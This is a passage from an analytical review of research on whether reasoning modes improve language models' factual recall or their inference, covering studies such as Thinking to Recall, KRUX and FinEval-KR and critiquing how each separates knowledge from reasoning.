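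The method also assumes that a model's answers without reasoning reflect all the facts it has learned. If reasoning helps the model recall more of them, *A* underestimates its knowledge, and δ includes some recall.

### Why reasoning helps with one-step facts

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption most directly in *Thinking to Recall*. They turned reasoning on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, and asked two sets of short factual questions without answer options. SimpleQA-Verified has 1,000 difficult questions, about 90% of which need only one step. The other set has 1,000 questions built from four templates, such as who wrote a given book.

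They sampled up to 100 answers to each question in each mode and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* answers would be right. Reasoning raised this chance for every model on both sets. The benefit was often larger with many attempts than with one, and in some cases the chance nearly doubled. With reasoning, the models therefore gave correct answers that they rarely or never gave without it, even in 100 attempts.

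Varied guessing could explain some of this, since a model that tries enough different years will eventually hit the right one. Guessing is less of a concern for the template-based questions, which ask for names of people, companies and music labels. Accuracy on a single attempt also rose.

If reasoning helped by breaking problems into steps, questions with more steps should gain more from it. SimpleQA-Verified labels questions that need several steps or some reasoning. The researchers compared these complex questions with the rest by calculating the relative improvement at each number of attempts from 1 to 100, then averaging the results with more weight on larger numbers of attempts. They found no evidence that complex questions gained more, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it was unclear whether complex questions gained at all. Few questions had these labels, so the margins of error are wide, and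 a moderate extra gain could have gone undetected.

#### Filler text

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer text before the answer gives it more computation, whatever the text contains. To test whether the extra computation alone could improve accuracy, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 0.206 with reasoning off to 0.262 with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on the template questions.

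To test whether the model was just better practised at answering with reasoning on, the researchers also tried using the phrase only once. The long filler did consistently better, so its length mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased with length up to about 2,000 tokens and declined from about 4,000.

The researchers report that filler never fully matched real reasoning over many attempts. On a single attempt, it came surprisingly close. With its own reasoning, the model scored about 28% on SimpleQA-Verified and 57% on the template questions, excluding a few questions from each set. Filler thus produced most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy, which is what an exam measures, even though it contained no written inferences.

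#### Recalled facts

The reasoning rarely contained a chain of deductions. More often, the model listed possible answers or recalled related facts. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that recalling one fact makes a related one easier to recall, an effect they called factual priming.

The researchers extracted the facts from each piece of reasoning and removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. With reasoning off, the model did considerably better when given the remaining facts than when given the same amount of filler. When they replaced the reasoning with this list of facts but left reasoning mode on, the model did as well on the template questions as with its full reasoning, although the list was much shorter.

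On one question, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, it incorrectly answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and supplied the rest of the list with reasoning off, and the model again answered correctly. When they supplied filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

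A list of facts could still contain a hint, because the researchers allowed it to mention the answer in other contexts. They repeated the test after removing every mention of the answer. The facts then helped less, but still considerably more than filler.

#### False facts

A model that recalls facts in its reasoning can also recall false ones. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in the reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the template questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

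Difficult questions probably lead to both false facts and wrong answers, so these gaps overstate the harm. The researchers therefore also compared different attempts at the same question. They plotted accuracy after a false fact against accuracy after only true ones and found slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. Equal accuracy would give a slope of 1. They take this as evidence of harm, but random error in the accuracy estimates would also lower the slope, and some estimates came from as few as ten attempts.

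Another of their calculations gives a better idea of the size of the effect. For each question, they kept only the attempts that mentioned facts, and accuracy averaged 30.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and 58.4% on the template questions. When they kept only the attempts whose facts were all true, accuracy rose to 31.3% and 59.8%. Avoiding false facts within a question added a little over one percentage point, so the harm seems to be real but much smaller than the raw gaps.

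#### From short answers to exams

Experiments without answer options may exaggerate how much retrieval matters on exams, because options can cue a fact that a model couldn't otherwise produce, which leaves less for reasoning to retrieve. This may be another reason why slow thinking helped so little with history and law in Yang, Gao and Wu's multiple-choice tests. Reasoning still improved recall in some multiple-choice tests, such as Thapa and colleagues' chain-of-thought experiment with a small Llama model.

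### Training a model to retrieve

Developers usually train reasoning models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, asked whether this training also teaches a model to reason well when recalling facts. They found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the trivia scores of four reasoning models by 0.8 points on average, but did not consistently help with mathematics. The models' usual reasoning was apparently not as good for recall as it could have been.

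They then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI reasoning model, on trivia questions, rewarding correct answers regardless of the reasoning. The model's score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new questions from the same collection, TriviaQA, and from 30.7% to 34.9% on questions people had typed into Google. On the difficult SimpleQA questions, it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance.

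The trained model's reasoning was only slightly longer, averaging 107 tokens instead of 94, and did not look consistently better. Often the model reached the right answer sooner. For example, before training it attributed *Plain Tales from the Hills* to Rabindranath Tagore and then to an "Abdul Hamid", but after training it wrote Rudyard Kipling's name and stopped.

Ma and Hewitt also measured how much reasoning helped before any of this training, by forcing models to leave the reasoning space empty. For GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning added 15 points on TriviaQA and 55 on competition mathematics. For Olmo-3-7B-Think, it added about 14 points on each. This may understate how much reasoning helped Olmo with mathematics, because with the reasoning space empty the model could still have worked through the problems in its visible answers.

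Training can also improve recall without reasoning. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train three small chat models that had to give short answers with no intermediate steps. They removed any test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions. On the Google questions, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, and the other two models gained 13 and 14 points. None improved meaningfully on SimpleQA.

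The training seems to have taught the models few new facts. Given 256 attempts at a question, the untrained models could usually produce the answers that the trained ones gave on the first try. Training made those answers more likely to come first. By Yang, Gao and Wu's definition, Llama's knowledge would have grown by 16 points, even though it had learned very little.

A better prompt can also sometimes help a chat model retrieve more facts. According to *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 led DeepSeek-V3 by 24 points on questions about medical codes. A prompt that guided V3 step by step through the hierarchy of codes cut the lead to seven points. Much of R1's advantage on these questions therefore came from better retrieval of facts that V3 had also stored.

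### What the gain from reasoning measures

The difference between a model's scores with reasoning on and off measures the net effect of the whole reasoning stage, including inference, factual recall, extra computation and any new mistakes. It also depends on how much the model still reasons with the mode off and how well its training prepared it to answer that way. Inference probably accounts for most of the gain on the LSAT, where the questions supply the information needed to answer them. On the Korean licensing exams, a model has to recall the law or the medicine before it can apply it, so the gains could come from better recall or better inference.

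Better recall can produce a larger gain on multi-step questions even when the model gets no better at drawing inferences. Consider again a model that combines facts perfectly and recalls each stored rare fact independently, as often as Gemini 3 Pro did in Calderon and colleagues' test. Turning reasoning on, with the same weights, raises its score from 63.3% to 83.4% on questions that need one such fact, a gain of 20 points. On questions that need three, the score rises from 25% to 58%, a gain of 33 points. The odds of a right answer also rise more on the three-fact questions, by a factor of 4.1 compared with 2.9.

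## Giving models the facts to see what reasoning adds

Better recall alone can produce a larger gain on multi-step questions, so a test of reasoning has to control for recall. One way is to put the necessary facts in the prompt. If a model answers a question correctly only when given the facts, it either lacked them or could not retrieve them. If it still fails with the facts, its reasoning is more likely to be at fault.

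Dou, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *FinEval-KR*, ran a simple version of this test on 200 finance problems that each need one formula. In one problem, an investor puts 50,000 yuan into a fund at the start of 2022, and by 7 April 2025 the investment is worth 67,000. The model must find the compound annual growth rate and ignore irrelevant figures, such as a dividend yield. The researchers gave two chat models each problem on its own, then with a list of the relevant variables and their values, and then with the formula as well.

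| | Problem alone | With values | With values and formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.0% | 72.4% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 80.5% | 92.5% |

Supplying the formula raised scores by 12 to 13.5 points, so both models had sometimes not known it or failed to recall it. In FinExam-10K, adding formulas made about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right, but those formulas came from a search. GPT-4o still got 7.5% of the problems wrong when it was given everything.

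But more than half of each model's gain came from the list of values, and those values were already in the question or followed from it. The list also shows how the examiner read the question. For the fund, it gives the number of years as 3, which leads to the answer in the key, about 10.2%. The actual period is nearly 3.3 years, which gives about 9.4%. A model that calculated the period exactly would lose the mark without the list and gain it with the list, even though it was never missing a fact.

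### Questions that reward more reasoning

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) presented the most thorough study of this kind, *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, at the machine-learning conference ICML. To test reasoning, they took ten existing collections of science questions and kept the topics that seemed to need both specialist knowledge and several steps of reasoning. The resulting set, SciReas, has 15,567 questions, but a model can still answer some of them in one step once it recalls the right fact.

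To find the others, the researchers gave the questions to o3-mini and o4-mini with the reasoning effort set to low and then to high. This setting limits how much the model writes before it answers, and the high setting cost six to eight times as much per question. SciReas-Pro consists of the 1,260 questions that at least one model got wrong at low effort and right at high effort. A model's stored facts are the same at both settings, so Li and colleagues infer that these questions need more reasoning, not more knowledge.

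In one question, 49 grams of potassium chlorate decomposes and gives off oxygen, which reacts with 10.8 grams of a metal sample that is 20% pure. The solver must find how much carbon would turn the resulting oxide back into metal. This requires identifying the metal as aluminium from two clues, checking that there is enough oxygen, and calculating the amount of oxide and then of carbon. The researchers left out a question about which of four molecules has a certain symmetry. Answering it mostly requires knowing the molecules' shapes.

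The inference is uncertain, because the same pattern would appear if a model recalled a constant at high effort but not at low effort. Li and colleagues attributed 90% of a sample of 80 failures to insufficient reasoning, and GPT-4.1's classification of the failures gave 91%. But both judgements rely on the written answers, in which a forgotten fact can look like a skipped step.

Some answers probably also changed from wrong to right by luck. SciReas-Pro includes 21 questions from SciEval. High effort changed each model's overall score on SciEval by only 0.4 points, and o3-mini's score fell.

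SciReas-Pro is also mostly a test of calculation. About 93% of its questions contain numbers, compared with about 64% in the larger set, and only five are about medicine. Extra reasoning effort therefore seems to help most on questions that require calculation, as in the Korean accountancy exams. SciReas-Pro provides little evidence about long clinical cases or legal problems.

### Facts from a stronger model

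The second part of the study, called KRUX, supplies the facts. It works in three steps:

1. A source model answers a question and writes out its reasoning.
2. DeepSeek-R1 reads the reasoning and lists the general facts in it, leaving out anything specific to the question.
3. The tested model receives this list, followed by the question. The researchers repeat this step five times with the facts in different orders.

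Li and colleagues tested two small chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and versions of each that they had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. The training questions came from competition mathematics, science and technology, or both. The table shows the scores on the 448-question version of GPQA, which gives four options per question.

| | Without R1's facts | With R1's facts | Gain in points |
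|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.27% | 47.19% | 11.9 |
| Trained on science | 41.63% | 52.50% | 10.9 |
| Trained on mathematics | 39.47% | 53.53% | 14.1 |
| Trained on both | 40.81% | 54.46% | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.13% | 43.57% | 15.4 |
| Trained on science | 38.95% | 53.17% | 14.2 |
| Trained on mathematics | 36.16% | 53.75% | 17.6 |
| Trained on both | 39.43% | 54.73% | 15.3 |

With R1's facts, the original Qwen model scored 5.6 points higher than the best of its trained versions did without them. The paper's figure of 10% or more for such leads is a relative difference. The trained versions gained about as much from the facts as the original models did.

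Li and colleagues conclude that retrieving the right knowledge is a key bottleneck, and that good facts can help a model more than reasoning training does. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second depends on the test. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama scored 60.5% with R1's facts, while its best reasoning-trained version scored 63.8% without them.

The result also depends on which model extracts the facts. When Qwen3-30B rather than R1 extracted them from the same reasoning, the original Qwen model scored 43.5% on GPQA with the facts, and its best trained version scored 43.1% without them. For Llama, the figures were 39.5% and 39.1%. Providing these facts therefore raised scores about as much as training did.

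#### Whether the lists gave away the answers

The gains would mean little if the lists contained the answers, so Li and colleagues read the facts from 100 pieces of reasoning and found no answers in them. They also gave each original model the facts from its own reasoning, which hardly changed its score. Qwen's fell from 35.3% to 34.2%, and Llama's rose from 28.1% to 29.1%.

The second check suggests that R1 did not add facts of its own while extracting. But the check can't rule out that lists from R1's reasoning reveal R1's answers. A list that revealed Qwen's answer would only lead Qwen to the answer it had already chosen, so Qwen's score would not change.

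The paper's examples give some reason for doubt. One question describes a therapy that makes cells skip a faulty section of a gene, and asks which of four structures the therapy does not involve: lariats, antisense molecules, R-loops or polyA tails. One of the "facts" from Qwen's reasoning is that the process does not involve R-loops, which directly answers the question. The list from R1's reasoning is less direct. It links antisense molecules and lariats to the relevant process, but describes R-loops as not directly involved and polyA tails as unrelated. Even without knowledge of the subject, a model could use this list to narrow the four options to two.

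### What training adds when the facts are the same

KRUX can also test whether reasoning training does more than help a model retrieve facts. If it doesn't, most of its benefit should disappear when the original and trained models are given the same facts. The table shows the three trained versions' average lead over the original model, calculated from the published scores. In the first column, each model has facts from its own reasoning. In the second, all the models have facts from R1's reasoning. LabBench is a set of questions on practical laboratory biology.

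| | Lead with own facts | Lead with R1's facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Qwen | 6.4 points | 6.3 points |
| GPQA, Llama | 9.1 | 10.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama | 13.1 | 9.5 |
| LabBench, Qwen | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| LabBench, Llama | 1.4 | 4.8 |

On GPQA, the training raised scores by as much when every model had R1's facts as when none did. On MMLU-Pro, supplying the facts cut the gain from training by more than half for Qwen and by over a quarter for Llama. So retrieval explains part of the gain on MMLU-Pro, but on GPQA the trained models must have been better at something else. They could have been better at drawing inferences from the facts, though they may also have recalled facts that R1's list left out.

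Even with R1's facts, the best trained versions got about 45% of the GPQA questions wrong. Some of these errors must have causes other than the tested model's reasoning, although supplying the facts was meant to isolate it. R1's own reasoning is sometimes mistaken, and its list of facts may then mislead the tested model or omit a fact it needs.

### Training on mathematics alone

The versions trained only on mathematics still improved on science questions. Either the mathematics itself was useful, or the practice in reasoning helped them recall scientific facts they had already learned.

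To decide between these, Li and colleagues extracted the facts from the mathematics-trained models' reasoning on GPQA and MMLU-Pro. They turned each fact into a multiple-choice question and tested both the original and the trained models on it. On the GPQA facts, Qwen scored 72.3% before training and 73.0% after, while Llama scored 70.9% before and 68.9% after. The MMLU-Pro results were just as close, so the training had apparently not taught the models these facts.

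The researchers then gave the original models facts from the trained models' reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, this raised Qwen's score to 63.7%, from 59.0% with facts from its own reasoning, and Llama's to 53.9%, from 47.7%. Qwen's gain on GPQA was smaller, from 34.2% to 36.9%, and could be due to chance. The trained models' reasoning brought up more useful facts than the original models' reasoning did, even though both knew the facts about equally well. This fits the factual priming that Gekhman and colleagues found with reasoning turned on.

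The same figures give a rough estimate of how much of the training's benefit came through recall. The mathematics-trained Qwen model scored 66.9% on MMLU-Pro, 7.9 points more than the original. Giving the original model only the trained model's facts raised its score by 4.6 points, or 59% of that gain. The share is 52% for Llama on MMLU-Pro and 51% for Qwen on GPQA. These shares are probably too high, because a list of facts can include conclusions the trained model reached by reasoning.

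The knowledge test also has a weakness, because its multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognise a fact. Calderon and colleagues found that models recognise some facts they can't produce, so the original model might have been worse at recalling these facts than its score suggests.

### Whether choosing the facts is part of reasoning

R1 wrote down its facts while solving the question, and choosing the relevant ones may have been most of what solving it required. In an example from Thapa and colleagues, a mechanic is wheezing and sweating and has contracted pupils. Suppose a model picks the wrong treatment unaided, but the right one when the prompt includes the fact that doctors treat organophosphate poisoning with atropine and pralidoxime. By KRUX's logic, the model lacked that fact or couldn't retrieve it. But it may have known the treatment and failed to make the diagnosis,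 which the supplied fact reveals.

Li and colleagues accept that supplying facts may narrow the model's search, and they describe the resulting gains as an upper bound. Their controls answer part of this objection. Giving a model its own facts leaves its score almost unchanged, so the mere presence of a list doesn't explain the gains. The original models also already knew most of the facts taken from the mathematics-trained models, so missing knowledge can't explain much of the gain from those facts.

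The controls don't show why a model failed to use a fact it had. It may have been unable to retrieve the fact or may not have recognized that it was relevant. In either case, the model would pass the knowledge test and benefit from the list.

The answer depends partly on how retrieval and reasoning are defined. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats the two as ends of a continuum. Deriving something new from information counts as reasoning, while identifying or recalling relevant information counts as retrieval if the information needs little transformation. In the mechanic's case, though, the treatment becomes relevant only after an inference from the symptoms, so supplying it also removes some reasoning.

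Researchers could separate the two problems by mixing the relevant facts with true but irrelevant ones from the same field, such as the treatments for asthma and heart failure. If a model gained as much from the mixed list as from the relevant facts alone, it had probably lacked the information or been unable to retrieve it. If most of the gain disappeared, the model's main difficulty was choosing the right fact.

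### Supplying the right passage

An anaesthesiology study included distractors of this kind, though search software chose most of the passages. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions*, Nguyen, Ruan and Chen (2026) tested models on three random samples of 100 practice questions from a review book and averaged the scores. In one condition, the prompt included the book's explanation of the correct answer. In another, the software searched 263 such explanations for relevant passages.

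| | No help | Explanation supplied | Search among 263 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 67% | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (chat) | 72% | 92% | 86% |

Supplying the explanation removed about 70% of each model's errors. An explanation of the correct answer contains the reasoning as well as the facts, so the questions then mainly test reading comprehension. The 70% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of errors caused by missing facts.

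Searching a standard anaesthesia textbook helped much less than searching the explanations. The textbook raised Llama-3-8B's score on all 350 questions from 50.3% to at most 56.6%, while the explanations raised it from 49% to 70% on the smaller samples. A textbook contains many of the necessary facts, but nobody has picked out the ones each question needs.

The larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, scored highest, with 96% when it was given the explanation and 89% when the software had to find it. Nguyen and colleagues examined 24 questions that this model got right in the first condition and wrong in the second. The search had missed the key evidence in 19 cases and found only weak or partly relevant material in four. In the remaining case, the model had relevant information but failed to use it. Because the model had answered all 24 questions correctly with the full explanation, this sample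 was unlikely to reveal many failures of reasoning.

Qwen3-32B led Qwen2.5-72B by one to six points in every condition. The paper's abstract describes this lead as significant, but the statistical tests in the body showed no significant difference between the two models.

### Blaming each error on knowledge or reasoning

In their main experiment, Dou and colleagues gave models a second attempt at the problems they got wrong to find the cause of each error. They had OpenAI's o1 write 9,782 finance problems and answers from nine textbooks, and tested 18 models. When a model got a problem wrong, a judge model found the first wrong step and listed the knowledge that seemed to be missing. The tested model then tried again with that knowledge in the prompt. If it succeeded, or made its first mistake at a later step, the researchers attributed the original error to missing knowledge. If it failed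 at the same step, they attributed the error to faulty reasoning.

They calculated two scores from these results:

Knowledge score = 1 − (knowledge points missed ÷ all knowledge points in the test)

Reasoning score = correct answers ÷ (all questions − errors blamed on knowledge)

The knowledge score counts each point once, however many questions it appears in, so the two scores are on different scales. A model that scores 94% on knowledge and 91% on reasoning isn't necessarily better at knowledge. Errors are easier to compare, so the last two columns of the table give them as a share of all questions, calculated from the published scores.

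| | Accuracy | Knowledge score | Reasoning score | Knowledge errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (chat) | 68.5% | 90.2% | 80.7% | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4.1 (chat) | 82.6% | 95.2% | 90.6% | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 82.7% | 94.3% | 90.8% | 8.9% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 87.0% | 95.2% | 93.5% | 6.9% | 6.1% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that knowledge is no longer the main bottleneck for the best models, because these models have similar knowledge scores and the reasoning score follows accuracy closely. But the reasoning score is calculated from the number of correct answers, so it would follow accuracy in any case. It can also rise when only knowledge improves. If GPT-4o learned every missing fact and corrected all its knowledge errors, its reasoning score would rise from 81% to about 84%.

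The errors suggest a different conclusion, since about half were classified as knowledge errors in each of the four models. From DeepSeek-V3 to R1, knowledge errors fell by 22% and reasoning errors by 28%. Both kinds also fell in He and colleagues' anaesthesiology test.

The rule probably attributes too many errors to missing knowledge. In one example, a model calculates a loan's monthly payments with the annual interest rate of 6% instead of the monthly rate of 0.5%. The judge lists the need to use a monthly rate as missing knowledge. But the model may have known this and slipped, and the hint points directly to its mistake. The objection about choosing facts is especially strong here, because the judge picks the fact after seeing both the wrong answer and the correct one.

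Finance experts agreed with 93% of the judge's decisions about the cause of an error, but a hint can correct a careless mistake as easily as a gap in knowledge. Some of the remaining errors may also come from flaws in the test itself, since R1 got only 13% of the questions wrong and the accuracy of the questions and answers in a checked sample was "above 90%".

### Scoring each step of the reasoning

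Other researchers examine what the model writes without changing the prompt. In *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o split each answer into steps and compare the fact in each step with medical textbooks. Their Knowledge Index is the share of steps whose facts agree with the textbooks.

Their second measure, information gain, uses perplexity, which is lower the more strongly a model expects a given text. After each step, a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B calculates the perplexity of the correct answer. If *P*ᵢ is the perplexity after step *i* and there are *t* steps, then:

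Information gain = [(*P*₀ − *P*₁) + (*P*₁ − *P*₂) + … + (*P*ₜ₋₁ − *P*ₜ)] ÷ *t*

The middle terms cancel, leaving (*P*₀ − *P*ₜ) ÷ *t*. The measure therefore depends only on the total reduction in perplexity and the number of steps. If one model writes twice as many steps as another and ends with the same perplexity, it gets half the score. The paper reports that supervised training on worked answers cut information gain by 38.9% on average, and describes this as a loss of reasoning quality. Some or all of the drop may just reflect longer answers.

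Wu and colleagues tested versions of two 7-billion-parameter models on five sets of medical questions. One was Qwen2.5-7B, and the other was a version that DeepSeek had trained, mostly on mathematics and code, to imitate R1's reasoning. Both then received the same medical training.

| | Accuracy | Knowledge Index | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, supervised | 52.8% | 63.4% | 2.347 |
| Qwen, supervised and reinforcement | 60.0% | 64.2% | 2.348 |
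| R1-trained Qwen, supervised | 38.1% | 56.5% | 2.249 |
| R1-trained Qwen, supervised and reinforcement | 31.5% | 54.3% | 2.309 |

The R1-trained version did much worse in medicine, which the researchers attribute to its narrow earlier training. In KRUX, training on mathematics alone improved science scores, which seems to conflict with this result, but Li and colleagues did not train their models further in a new field.

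Across these tests, the Knowledge Index followed accuracy more closely than information gain did, and Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the medical question sets depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. The evidence is thin because it comes from a few model versions, all the same size. The table also shows that reinforcement learning added more than seven points to Qwen's accuracy while the Knowledge Index rose by less than one and information gain stayed the same, so neither measure accounts for the improvement.

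Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage raised Qwen's Knowledge Index from 49.7% to 60.2%. Like Thapa and colleagues, Wu and colleagues suggest that such training helps a model avoid lines of thought that contain false facts. In one example, a patient loses hearing after chemotherapy, and the answer depends on which drug was responsible and how it works. The model with only supervised training chose carboplatin and gave the wrong mechanism. After reinforcement learning, it correctly chose cisplatin.

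True but irrelevant facts also raise the Knowledge Index. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (2025) instead measures the share of needed facts that appear in the reasoning. For Llama-3.1-8B, this share was 92.5% when the final answer was right and 82.9% when it was wrong. So the model had usually recalled most of the facts it needed even when it failed, although a single missing fact can make an answer wrong.
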